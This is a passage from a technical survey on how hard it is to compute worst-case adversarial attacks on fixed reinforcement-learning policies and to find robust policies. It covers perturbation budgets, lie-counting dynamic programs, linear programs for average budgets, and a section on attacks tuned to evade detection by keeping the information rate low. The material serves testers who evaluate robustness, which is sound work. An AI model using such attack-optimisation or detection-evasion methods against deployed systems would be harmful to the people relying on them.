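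This proof shows that the exact worst case is hard to compute, but estimating it may be easier. With 50 vertices and $\gamma=1/2$, cycles of length 49 and 50 give values that differ by less than $10^{-15}$, which doesn't matter to a tester who needs the value only to within 0.01.

### One distribution shared by every state

A different reduction, in which the attacker controls only one probability distribution, also rules out some approximations. It uses *cliques*, which are sets of vertices in an undirected graph where every two vertices are joined by an edge. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of a given size is NP-hard. Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding the proof.

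The states are the vertices plus a separate start state. The attacker chooses a distribution $p$ over the vertices, and from every state the victim moves to a vertex drawn from $p$. A move between two vertices gives a reward of 0 if an edge joins them and 1 if not, so staying at the same vertex gives a reward of 1. The first move, out of the start state, gives a reward of 0.

With $\gamma=1/2$, the discount weights of all later moves add up to 1, so the victim's value is the probability that two independent draws from $p$ give vertices with no edge between them. If $p$ is uniform over a clique of size $k$, the only such pairs are repeats of the same vertex, and the value is $1/k$. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that the attacker does best by spreading $p$ evenly over a largest clique, so the worst-case value is $1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is that clique's size.

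In a graph with $n$ vertices, changing $\omega$ by one changes this value by more than $1/n^2$. With 100 vertices, the change is at least $1/9900$. An algorithm that could get within any error $\epsilon$ of the value in time polynomial in both the input's length and $1/\epsilon$ would therefore find the size of the largest clique in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. For rectangular problems with a fixed discount factor, by contrast, the number of rounds value iteration needs grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

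The problem becomes easy if the reward does not depend on the next state. The choice of $p$ then affects only the victim's future, and the same $p$ is worst in every state, namely the one that minimises

$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,W(s').$$

The attacker loses nothing by having to use the same distribution everywhere. Grand-Clément extends this result to several shared distributions $w^1,\dots,w^r$ that the attacker chooses independently. If each row of the transition table is a known weighted average of these distributions, and rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst-case value is the same as if all the rows were independent. Goh and colleagues use sets of this kind to assess a screening test for colorectal cancer, with a cost or reward attached to each state. Their method can represent two rows that always change together.

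A tester can't avoid the clique problem by adding the previous vertex to the state. The reward would then no longer depend on the next state, but each state would be a pair of vertices, and the pairs that can come next would depend on the current vertex. So the rows would no longer be averages of a few shared distributions.

Ties between rewards alone cause no difficulty. If the attacker can't change the transitions, a fixed policy takes each action in each state with a fixed discounted frequency. The victim's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by those frequencies, so it is linear in the rewards. A linear program can find the worst rewards in any polytope, even if the polytope's constraints link every state.

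The worst attack can be hard to compute even when rewards are tied to transitions only within a single state. In another reduction by Grand-Clément, the attacker chooses a distribution $x$ over the vertices for the victim's first move, after which nothing more happens. The reward for moving to vertex $j$ must be minus the total probability that $x$ gives to the neighbours of $j$. The probabilities and rewards are both linear in $x$, so the expected reward, which multiplies them, is quadratic. Its minimum is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, so computing the minimum again gives that size.

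### Short lists and large joint sets

Tied changes don't make the worst attack hard to compute if the attacker has only a short list of options. A tester can compute the victim's value under each candidate environment or distortion by solving one linear system per candidate, then pick the candidate with the lowest value. This takes polynomial time because the list of candidates is part of the input.

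The reductions need a set that is very large but has a short description. In the Hamiltonian-cycle reduction, a list of the graph's edges describes the whole set. But with 20 vertices and every edge present, the attacker can choose among $20!$ (about $2.4\times10^{18}$) deterministic matrices and all their weighted averages.

The same thing can happen with a camera. Suppose its lens has $n$ spots, and the attacker chooses once, before the episode, which spots to black out. Given a 3-SAT formula, create one state for each clause, and let every episode start in a random clause state and end after one action. In each state, the policy sees the clause's number and the three spots for that clause's variables. It takes an action with reward 0 if reading dark spots as "true" makes the clause true, and an action with reward 1 otherwise. A table with eight rows per clause describes this policy completely.

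The attacker can reduce the expected reward to 0 exactly when a single pattern of dark spots satisfies every clause, so finding the worst pattern is NP-hard. If the attacker could choose a new pattern in each state, the problem would be trivial, because any one clause is easy to satisfy.

A change to one physical parameter falls between these cases. The parameter can take infinitely many values, and testing only the extremes can miss the worst one. Suppose $\theta$ measures how slippery a floor is. A robot slides onto a ramp with probability $\theta$, and once there it tips over with probability $1-\theta$, because it tips only if its wheels grip. The overall probability that it tips over is $\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0 at both extremes and peaks at 0.25 when $\theta=0.5$.

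Junges and colleagues study models in which the transition probabilities are polynomials in a set of shared parameters. They ask whether some choice of parameter values pushes the probability of reaching a target state above or below a threshold. For a fixed policy, an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed in advance. If the number can grow with the input, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a root, which is NP-hard.

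Both results carry over to discounted reward. To apply the polynomial-time algorithm, we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let the episode stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. When it stops, the victim moves to the target with probability equal to the current rescaled reward. The probability of reaching the target is then $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) reports that the many-parameter problem is just as hard when the process can never revisit a state. Adding waiting states makes every route to the target equally long, so discounting multiplies the probability of reaching it by a known constant. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from long horizons or loops.

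### Falling short of the best policy

Even if the attacker can choose separately in each state, the tester's measure of damage can tie the states together. A low worst-case value doesn't always reflect badly on a policy, because some changes to the environment would hurt any policy. A tester might prefer to measure how far the victim falls short of the best policy *for the same environment*:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\big[V^{*}_P(s)-V^{\pi}_P(s)\big].$$

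In the three-state model with a good and a bad state, suppose the attacker can set each action's probability of reaching the good state anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A victim that always takes the first action has a worst-case value of 0.47, which occurs when that action's probability is 0.1. If the second action's probability is also 0.1, no policy does better, so the shortfall is 0. If it is 0.9, the best policy earns 4.26, so the shortfall is 3.79.

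For a short list of environments, the shortfall is still easy to compute, since a tester can solve one MDP for each. For large sets it can be hard. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some allowed environment makes a fixed policy's shortfall exceed a given limit. This holds for every fixed rational $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, even if the set is sa-rectangular, every transition probability has its own interval, and the rewards are known exactly.

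An attacker who minimises only the victim's value always benefits from making later states worse. When the attacker maximises the shortfall instead, making a later state worse may backfire by lowering the best policy's value more than the victim's. Whether it does can depend on the attacker's choices in other states, so the attacker can't choose what to do in each state separately.

The proof starts from Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Let the graph have $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, give each edge an arbitrary direction $(i,j)$, and set $H=m+1$. For each vertex $i$, the attacker controls two probabilities, $x_i$ and $y_i$, which belong to different states and can take any values between 0 and 1. Song and Marrero use the function

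$$F(x,y)=H\sum_i\big(1-x_i-y_i+2x_iy_i\big)+\sum_{(i,j)}\big(x_i+y_j-2x_iy_j\big).$$

$F$ is linear in each number when the others are held fixed, so it has a maximum at which every number is 0 or 1. At such a point, each term of the first sum is 1 if $x_i=y_i$ and 0 if not. Making an unequal pair equal adds $H$ to $F$ and reduces the second sum by at most $m$, so all pairs are equal at the maximum. The shared value of $x_i$ and $y_i$ then gives the group of vertex $i$, and the second sum counts the edges between the groups. The maximum of $F$ is therefore $Hn$ plus the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, this is $4\times3+2=14$.

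Song and Marrero then build an MDP with $4n+3$ states. Some routes through it depend on both $x_i$ and $y_j$, which produces the products in $F$. At the start, the victim takes one of two actions, and the other is better by $\eta F(x,y)$, where $\eta$ is a known positive constant. The victim has no choice in any other state, so its shortfall is $\eta F(x,y)$. This can exceed $\eta(Hn+k-\tfrac12)$ exactly when the graph has a cut of at least $k$ edges. The allowed set lets $x_i$ and $y_i$ vary independently, but the attacker has to make them equal to maximise the shortfall.

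Checking only the corners of the allowed set isn't enough either, although it is enough to find the worst-case value in a rectangular problem. In an example from Song and Marrero with three states and $\gamma=0.9$, only one row of transition probabilities is uncertain. The largest shortfall at a corner is about 1.43, but a row inside the set gives about 1.63.

A tester can still quickly compute an upper bound on the shortfall. For rectangular sets, robust value iteration finds the highest value any policy could achieve in any allowed environment and the victim's lowest value across those environments. The shortfall can't exceed the difference between the two. The bound may be loose because the two values can come from different environments. If every state had only one action, for example, the true shortfall would be zero, but the bound could still be positive.

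Bounds can be tight enough for practical use if they account for the parameters that actions share. In a study of blood-pressure treatment, Song and Marrero limited the shortfall to 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. They could offer a choice of treatments guaranteed to stay within that limit to 93.6% of the about 32.0 million US adults with more than one admissible treatment.

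## Limits on the attacker's budget, visibility and information

A budget makes an attacker's later options depend on its earlier choices. If an attacker can falsify only three observations per episode, falsifying one now leaves two for later, so the current state alone no longer determines what the attacker may do. The worst attack can still be computed in polynomial time under some budgets, but computing it is NP-hard under others.

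### A fixed number of lies

In 2017, Lin and colleagues limited the attacker to $\Gamma$ perturbations in an episode of $L$ steps:

$$\min_{b,\delta}\ R_1(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar s_t=s_t+b_t\delta_t,\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\quad \sum_{t=1}^{L}b_t\le\Gamma.$$

Here $R_1$ is the victim's expected return, $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, and $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker uses it. Their heuristic was to strike whenever the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities passed a threshold. On five Atari games, this used a quarter as many strikes as striking at every step and did as much damage.

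The exact problem becomes tractable if the attacker's state includes the number of lies left. Let $W(s,k)$ be the victim's worst-case value from state $s$ when the attacker has $k$ lies left, and let

$$Q(s,\bar s,j)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s',j)\Big].$$

With no lies left, $W(s,0)$ is the unattacked value. Otherwise, the attacker either tells the truth and keeps its budget or lies and uses up one unit:

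$$W(s,k)=\min\Big\{Q(s,s,k),\ \min_{\bar s\in B(s),\,\bar s\ne s}Q(s,\bar s,k-1)\Big\}.$$

This is an ordinary MDP with $|S|(\Gamma+1)$ states. If the original model has 1,000 states and the budget is 10 lies, the new one has 11,000 states. The budget never goes up, so an algorithm can solve the copy with no lies left first, then the copy with one, and so on. If the episode ends after exactly $L$ steps, the algorithm must also keep separate values for each step. Either way, the attacker can compute the optimal attack in polynomial time from explicit tables.

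When the attacker's budget is limited, the optimal attack depends on how much of it remains. Ignoring discounting, suppose a lie now would reduce the victim's return by 1, and the victim has an even chance of next entering a state where a lie would reduce it by 10. An attacker with one lie left should wait, because waiting reduces the return by 5 on average, but an attacker with two should lie immediately.

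A very large $\Gamma$ could keep the computation from taking polynomial time, because a budget of a million takes seven digits to write but requires a million and one copies of the states. In an episode of $L$ steps, however, any budget above $L$ is the same as no limit, and in an endless discounted problem a large budget is almost the same as no limit. The attacker can follow the optimal unlimited attack until the lies run out, which takes at least $\Gamma$ steps. If no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the victim's expected discounted reward is then at most $2R\gamma^\Gamma/(1-\gamma)$ higher than under the unlimited attack. For $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a budget of a hundred lies is enough to bring that reward within 0.0006 of the unlimited worst case.

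Researchers attacking neural-network policies use the same extra state variable. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) train an attacker against self-driving policies under Lin and colleagues' limit, and the attacker's inputs include the number of attacks it has left.

### Lies at different prices

In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give each attacker a budget for the whole episode, and deceiving some victims may use more of it than deceiving others. Their dynamic program includes every attacker's remaining budget in the state. In a test with two attackers, two victims and five steps, the optimal attack reduced the victims' reward to about 51% of its unattacked level, compared with about 84% under random attacks. They also study budgets that refill at every step, which don't have to be included in the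 state because nothing carries over.

Keeping the unspent budget in the state works well when costs are small whole numbers. If costs can be any numbers, the problem becomes NP-hard. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove that finding the best plan for a decision-maker who must never exceed a budget is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, if costs and rewards can change from step to step. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which can also be expressed as an attack on a fixed policy.

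Suppose the victim passes through $n$ states in a fixed order. In state $i$, a lie uses $w_i$ of the attacker's budget and lowers the victim's return by $v_i$, but does not change where the victim goes next. The attacker must choose the most damaging set of lies that fits the budget, which is exactly the knapsack problem. Discounting doesn't make the problem easier, because scaling up the later rewards cancels it.

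For example, let the budget be 10 and consider three possible lies:

| Lie | Price | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 7 |
| Second | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 |

The first lie does the most damage per unit of budget, but it leaves too little budget for another, so an attacker who tells it does 7 damage in total. The other two lies together use exactly 10 units of budget and do 10 damage.

The running time of McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm depends on how many different totals of the budget the attacker might have used. If each lie uses a whole number of units and the budget is $B$, there are at most $B+1$ possible totals. A limit on the number of lies is the case where each lie uses one unit. If the lies use 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units, every subset of lies has a different total, so the number of totals can double with each additional lie.

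An approximate answer takes much less time to compute. McMahan and Zhu round every cost down to a multiple of some unit, which reduces the number of possible totals. The resulting plan is at least as good as the best plan within the budget, but it may exceed the budget slightly. On random knapsack instances, their exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate one handled 100 steps in 2 seconds and was guaranteed to exceed the budget by at most 10%.

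A tester can use this method to bound the budgeted worst case from both sides. The victim's value under the over-budget attack is a lower bound. Running the method again with the budget divided by 1.1 gives an attack within the original budget, and the victim's value under that attack is an upper bound.

McMahan and Zhu also prove that with two or more budgets, even approximating the optimum is NP-hard. That result relies on problems in which it is hard to find any plan that stays within the budgets, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can always do nothing without using any budget.

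Budgets can also limit the size of perturbations. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) limits the combined size of all changes to the victim's actions within a time window. The actions are continuous, so the remaining budget can take infinitely many values. The researchers search for an attack by gradient descent, which in general finds only a local optimum. Even so, the resulting attack did significantly more damage than one that used the same total budget without looking ahead.

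### Choosing the targets in advance

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits the number of states whose transition probabilities or rewards may deviate from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes a version in which the attacker decides during the episode and may deviate at most $k$ times along any path. As with lies, $k+1$ copies of the states are enough to track how many deviations have been used. The decision-maker can also see this count, but a fixed policy that looks only at the current state ignores it, so the attacker's problem is the same whether or not the count is visible.

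A more general condition is *k-rectangularity*, which applies to episodes that visit each state at most once. It requires that, whatever the attacker has done so far, at most $k$ different sets of options can remain for the states still to come. A rectangular set has $k=1$, because earlier choices never affect later options. A budget of $K$ deviations has $k=K+1$. Under this condition, the attack MDP needs at most $k|S|$ states, but $k$ can be exponentially large. For example, if the attacker's changes must be consistent with at least one of $l$ rectangular sets, any combination of those sets may still be possible partway through an episode, so $k$ can approach $2^l$.

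The problem becomes much harder if the attacker has to pick its targets before the episode. For example, a victim might move around an undirected graph with $n$ vertices, each with at least one edge. It starts at a random vertex, earns 1 for each step it spends at a vertex, and then moves to a random neighbour. The attacker can sabotage $K$ vertices in advance, and a victim leaving a sabotaged vertex falls into a trap where it earns nothing.

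The victim always earns 1 at its first vertex. With probability at least $(n-K)/n$, that vertex is not sabotaged, and the victim then earns another $\gamma$ at a neighbour. Its value is therefore at least

$$1+\gamma\,\frac{n-K}{n}.$$

The attacker reaches this minimum only if every neighbour of every unsabotaged vertex is sabotaged, so that the victim never gets to a third vertex. Every edge must therefore have at least one sabotaged end, which makes the sabotaged vertices a *vertex cover*. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of size $K$ is NP-hard.

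An attacker who can wait to see where the victim starts needs to compromise only one location. It sets the trap at the victim's first vertex, which leaves the victim with a value of 1. So a tester who limits an attacker to $K$ compromised locations has to specify whether the attacker chooses them before or during the episode.

### A limit on the average number of lies

An attacker who runs many episodes may care only about staying within budget on average. This limit is easier to handle than a strict one, because a linear program can find the optimal attack no matter how much of the budget each manipulation uses.

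The program's variables are the probabilities $x_t(s,\bar s)$ that the true state at step $t$ is $s$ and the attacker shows $\bar s$. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, let $c(s,\bar s)$ be the price of showing $\bar s$ in $s$, and let $\bar P(s'\mid s,\bar s)$ be the transition probabilities of the attack MDP. The victim's expected reward in one step is $\rho(s,\bar s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\,r(s,a)$. For an episode of $L$ steps and an average budget of $\beta$, the program is

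$$\min_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\gamma^t\sum_{s,\bar s}x_t(s,\bar s)\,\rho(s,\bar s)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{\bar s}x_0(s,\bar s)=\mu(s),\qquad \sum_{\bar s}x_{t+1}(s',\bar s)=\sum_{s,\bar s}\bar P(s'\mid s,\bar s)\,x_t(s,\bar s),$$

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s,\bar s}c(s,\bar s)\,x_t(s,\bar s)\le\beta.$$

The variables are defined only for allowed pairs, those with $\bar s\in B(s)$. The first two constraints make the probabilities consistent with the start of the episode and with the transitions, and the last enforces the budget. In state $s$ at step $t$, the attacker shows $\bar s$ with probability $x_t(s,\bar s)/\sum_{\bar s'}x_t(s,\bar s')$.

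In the four-state example of an observation attack, the optimal unlimited attack tells the truth in $s_1$ and lies in $s_2$, which lowers the victim's value from 9.1 to −7.1. If the attacker lies in $s_2$ with probability $q$, the victim's value is

$$1+0.9\,\big[(1-q)\times 9+q\times(-9)\big]=9.1-16.2\,q.$$

With at most 0.5 expected lies per episode, the best attack has $q=0.5$ and leaves the victim 1.0. An attacker who doesn't randomise has to lie in every episode or in none. Lying in every episode breaks the limit, so this attacker can't lie at all, and the victim keeps 9.1.

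Giving the attacker a fixed penalty for each lie, instead of a limit, turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP but doesn't produce this attack. The attacker always lies in $s_2$ if the penalty is below 16.2 and never does if it is above. At exactly 16.2 both choices are equally good, and the MDP doesn't determine how often the attacker should lie. With a single average budget, some optimal attack randomises in at most one state at one step, because a corner of the feasible region has at most one more nonzero variable than there are reachable state-step pairs.

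For an endless discounted problem, a program can drop the index $t$ by using discounted frequencies, but a lie at step $t$ then counts as only $\gamma^t$ of a lie. The attack above lies at step 1 in half of all episodes, so its discounted count is 0.45.

An average limit allows some attacks that a strict one forbids. For example, an average of one lie per episode permits a hundred lies in one episode out of every hundred, if the rest have none. Any attack that stays within a strict budget also stays within it on average, so the linear program gives a lower bound on the victim's value under the strict budget. In the knapsack example, the linear program's attack always includes the first lie and includes one of the others with probability 0.8. On average, it uses 10 units of the budget and does 11 units of damage, while the best attack under the strict budget does 10.

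### Avoiding detection

Researchers often limit the size of perturbations to keep attacks unnoticed. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, argue that small perturbations aren't necessarily hard to detect, since even a small change to an action may cause transitions that the victim would rarely see otherwise. They study an attacker who replaces the victim's chosen action $a$ with $\hat a$. The victim doesn't see the replacements, but it sees the states and the actions it chose, and looks for a change in how the states respond to those actions.

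If the attacker picks $\hat a$ with probability $\phi(\hat a\mid s,a)$, the victim sees transitions with probabilities

$$P^\phi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\hat a}\phi(\hat a\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,\hat a).$$

The *information rate* measures how much evidence of the attack each step provides on average:

$$I=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s'}P^\phi(s'\mid s,a)\,\ln\frac{P^\phi(s'\mid s,a)}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\Big].$$

The quantity $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between transitions with and without the attack, averaged over the states the attacked victim visits in the long run and the actions it chooses there. If the victim accepts one false alarm every $T$ steps on average, then for large $T$ even the best detector needs about $\ln(T)/I$ steps to notice the attack.

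For example, suppose every action normally succeeds with probability 0.9, and the victim accepts one false alarm every 10,000 steps. An attack that lowers the probability to 0.8 has an information rate of 0.044 and takes about 200 steps to detect. An attack that lowers the probability to 0.1 has a rate of 1.76 and takes about five steps.

Russo and Proutiere ask for the attack that most reduces the victim's reward while keeping $I\le\epsilon$. They find this hard to solve directly, so they make two changes. First, they replace $I$ with an upper bound that averages the divergences of the individual replacement actions, instead of taking the divergence of their mixture. Second, they discount the information rate in the same way as the reward, which changes it little if the discount factor is close to 1. These changes give a linear program like the one for expected lies, with the divergences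 as the weights in the budget constraint. Its optimal attack generally randomises.

The upper bound can make an attack look much easier to detect than it is. Suppose the victim's action leads to a good state with probability 0.5, and a quarter of the time the attacker replaces it with one that does so with probability 0.1. The victim sees a success rate of 0.4, so the actual information rate is 0.020, while the upper bound is 0.092. A tester who relies on the bound may therefore miss attacks that do more damage and still meet the true limit.

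The problem is tractable even without the first change. Let $x(s,a,\hat a)$ be the frequency with which the victim chooses $a$ in $s$ and the attacker replaces it with $\hat a$. The information rate is a sum of convex terms $u\ln(u/v)$, where $u$ and $v$ are linear in these frequencies. Minimising the victim's reward subject to $I\le\epsilon$ is therefore a convex optimisation problem, as long as the reward and the rate depend on the same frequencies. Standard algorithms can solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Russo and Proutiere considered the problem difficult even for long-run average reward, where the frequencies match, but convexity makes that case easier because the rate appears only as an upper limit. The difficulty remains when the reward is discounted and the information rate is not, because the two then depend on different frequencies.

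They tested their attacks on a shop that holds up to 35 items and reorders stock under uncertain demand. At a similar loss of reward, the randomised attack from the linear program took about three times as long to detect as an attack that limited how far each order could change. They also tried penalising detectability instead of limiting it, using attacks that did not randomise. The information rate was about 0.56 below a certain penalty weight and 0 above it, similar to the jump at 16.2 in the four-state example.

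A tester can also reverse the question and ask how hard it could be to detect an attack that lowers the victim's average reward to a given level. Russo and Proutiere give a linear program for this too, again using the upper bound. A tester can use it to compare policies by how long an attack could do a given amount of harm before the victim noticed.

### An attacker who can't see the true state

So far, the attacker has always known the true state. Suppose the victim in the four-state example starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and the attacker can't tell which. At each step, it can only decide whether to swap the two observations. If it swaps at the first step, the victim gets 9 from $s_1$ and −9 from $s_2$, an average of 0. If it waits and swaps at the second step, the victim gets −7.1 from $s_1$ and 9 from $s_2$, an average of 0.95. This attacker can therefore lower the average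 from 9.05 to 0 at best, while an attacker that sees the state can lower it to −8.05.

A tester can always compute the victim's worst-case value against an attacker who sees everything. This is a lower bound on the victim's value against an attacker who sees less, but as the example shows, it may be far too pessimistic. Computing the exact value means solving a POMDP in which the attacker is the decision-maker.

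The problem is hard because an attacker who can't distinguish two situations has to act the same way in both, so it can't choose the best action for each separately. The 3-SAT reduction with the camera lens therefore also works for an attacker who sees nothing. The episode starts in a random clause hidden from the attacker, and at step $i$ the attacker makes variable $x_i$ true by lying or false by telling the truth. The victim earns a reward only if its clause ends up unsatisfied, so finding the optimal attack is again NP-hard.

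An attacker who receives partial information during the episode faces an even harder problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that solving a POMDP over a given finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. The result applies when the model is given explicitly and the policy may depend on everything the decision-maker has seen. The same paper proves that fully observed MDPs are P-complete, which means that they can be solved in polynomial time but that using many processors at once probably can't make solving them dramatically faster.

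The hardness result also applies to attacks on fixed policies. Any POMDP can be extended with one false observation for each action, which always makes the victim take that action. An attacker who can show the victim any of these observations can choose every action the victim takes. To find the optimal attack, the attacker has to solve the original POMDP with the signs of the rewards reversed.

The problem is hard partly because the attacker's plan can be very large. With two possible signals per step, an attacker may need a different response to each of $2^{50}$ histories after 50 steps. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers only policies with a short description. Finding the best of these is complete for $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class that contains NP, so an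 attacker with a short plan may be unable to calculate efficiently how much damage the plan does.

The problem can be impossible to solve exactly when there is no limit on the number of steps. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports that Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a given value. The result covers all the main ways of scoring a policy and holds even if the decision-maker sees nothing.

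For discounted reward, the impossibility applies only to exact answers. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after the first 66 steps change the total by less than 0.01. An algorithm can therefore approximate the worst case by solving a 66-step problem, though trying every possible plan would take far too long.

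## Why finding a robust policy can be harder than attacking a fixed one

A tester takes the policy as given, but someone who trains policies can choose one. If $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$, the trainer wants the policy with the highest worst-case value:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ V^{\pi,\nu}.$$

The results so far concern only the minimum over attacks. Adding the maximum over policies turns the problem into a leader-follower game, or *Stackelberg game*. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker, knowing that policy, responds with the best attack on it. McMahan and colleagues argue for this order of play because a defence against one particular attack is unreliable. The attacker can switch to another attack, or lie about its method so that the defender chooses a policy that suits the attacker.

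In the four-state example, false observations lower the value of the policy that is best without an attack from 9.1 to −7.1 in $s_1$. A policy that always plays up, whatever it observes, is worth 9 from either state under any attack. If the victim always starts in $s_1$ and can count its steps, it can earn 9.1 under any attack by ignoring its observations and playing right first and up second. The best defence against false observations can therefore require memory, even though the best policy for an ordinary MDP never does.

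### When the victim can't trust its observations

McMahan and colleagues prove that finding a good defence is NP-hard by turning any POMDP into a defence problem. Suppose each state $s$ of the POMDP produces one fixed observation $o(s)$. POMDPs with random observations can be rewritten this way by making the observation part of the state. Use one of the states that produce each observation as its label, so that every observation is also the name of a state. Then let

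$$B(s)=\{o(s)\}.$$

The attacker has only one option in each state, and the victim sees exactly what the decision-maker in the POMDP would see. The best defence is therefore the best policy for the POMDP. Finding the worst attack, by contrast, is trivial because only one attack is possible.

This allowed set is unusual because it excludes the true state $s$, but adding $s$ would not make the defender's problem any easier. The attacker could still report $o(s)$, so the victim would gain nothing. The attacker would gain nothing from reporting $s$ either, because the victim could treat that report as $o(s)$.

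The 3-SAT construction for an attacker who sees nothing also works with the roles reversed. Each episode picks one of $m$ clauses at random and hides it from the victim. At step $i$, the attacker can report only the number $i$, and the victim's action makes $x_i$ true or false. The victim earns 1 at the end if the hidden clause is true. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is worth 1 if the formula has a satisfying assignment and at most $1-1/m$ if it doesn't. Accepting a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best doesn't make the problem easier, because multiplying the rewards by $2\epsilon m$ makes the gap at least $2\epsilon$. McMahan and colleagues state the hardness result for every $\epsilon>0$, even if both sides use only policies without memory.

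Finding a robust policy is hard for the same reason that planning an attack is hard when the attacker can't see the true state. The victim has to act the same way whenever it sees the same observation.

### One step of backward induction

If the victim always sees the true state, it can choose its action separately in each one. For episodes of fixed length, McMahan and colleagues then find an optimal defence in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. Let $V_h(s)$ be the best worst-case value from state $s$ at step $h$. Against action attacks,

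$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{\hat a\in B(s,a)}\Big[r(s,\hat a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\hat a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

In the cliff-road example, the attacker can raise the car's chosen steering setting by at most 1. Suppose the expression in brackets is 8 for setting 0, 10 for setting 1 and −50 for setting 2, which sends the car over the edge.

| Setting the victim chooses | Settings the attacker can produce | Worst result |
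|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | −50 |
| 2 | 2 | −50 |

Without an attacker the victim would choose setting 1, but the defence chooses setting 0, so $V_h(s)=8$. The algorithm repeats this for every state before moving to the previous step, using on the order of $|S|^2|A|+|S||A|^2$ operations per step. Randomising can't help the victim, because the attacker sees the drawn action before replacing it. If the attacker can also move the victim to another state, the algorithm replaces $V_{h+1}(s')$ with its lowest value over the states in $B(s')$.

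McMahan and colleagues state this result for attackers with any aim, but their recursion can fail unless the attacker wants to minimise the victim's reward. Suppose the attacker can place the victim in state A or state B for a single step. In A, the victim earns 5 and the attacker 1. In B, one action gives the victim 1 and the attacker 2, and the other gives both 0. Backward induction picks the first action in B, so the attacker chooses B and the victim earns 1. If the victim instead commits to the second action in B, the attacker prefers A and the victim earns 5.

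On the grid with lava, the defence algorithm found the route that passes between the two regions where the attacker can interfere, so the victim keeps its value of 3 under the strongest attack. But the defender knew where attacks could happen. If the attacker could also have interfered between the two regions, no route to the goal would have been safe.

### Two possible environments

Finding a robust policy can be hard even if the victim sees every state correctly. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers an attacker who picks one of just two environments before the episode starts. A tester can find the worse one for a fixed policy by solving two linear systems. However, Li proves that finding the policy with the lowest worst-case cost is NP-hard.

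The proof uses the *set partition* problem, which is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For each number $w_t$, the victim passes through a state with two actions. In the first environment, the first action incurs a penalty of $w_t$ and the second incurs none. In the second environment, the penalties are swapped. A deterministic victim therefore incurs each $w_t$ in exactly one environment, so its two total penalties add up to the sum of the list. The larger total is at least half that sum, and equals half exactly when the victim's choices split the list into two groups with equal sums. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the victim can limit its worst-case penalty to 8, which is half of 16. With 3, 5 and 10, half the sum is 9, but the lowest worst-case penalty it can achieve is 10.

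A victim that flips a coin in every state would have an expected cost of half the sum in both environments, whatever the numbers. Li rules this out by adding a second decision. In the first environment, playing L leads to a state that costs $w_t$, and playing L again there costs another 1. In the second environment, R has these effects instead. If the victim plays L with probability $p$ in the first state and $q$ in the second, its expected costs in the two environments add up to

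$$w_t+pq+(1-p)(1-q).$$

This equals $w_t$ only if the victim is certain to play L then R, or certain to play R then L. A policy that reaches half the sum therefore can't randomise, and its choices again split the list evenly.

Set partition is hard only when the numbers are very large, so Li's proofs leave open whether a good approximation is easy to find.

### When even a rough answer is hard to find

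Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a good approximation can also be NP-hard when the list of environments is longer. They turn a 3-SAT formula into a problem with one environment per clause. Each environment sends the victim from the start to its clause's state, where the victim picks one of the clause's three variables. The victim then moves to that variable's state and chooses "true" or "false". If this choice makes the clause true, the victim receives no penalty from then on. Otherwise, it receives a penalty of 1 per step forever.

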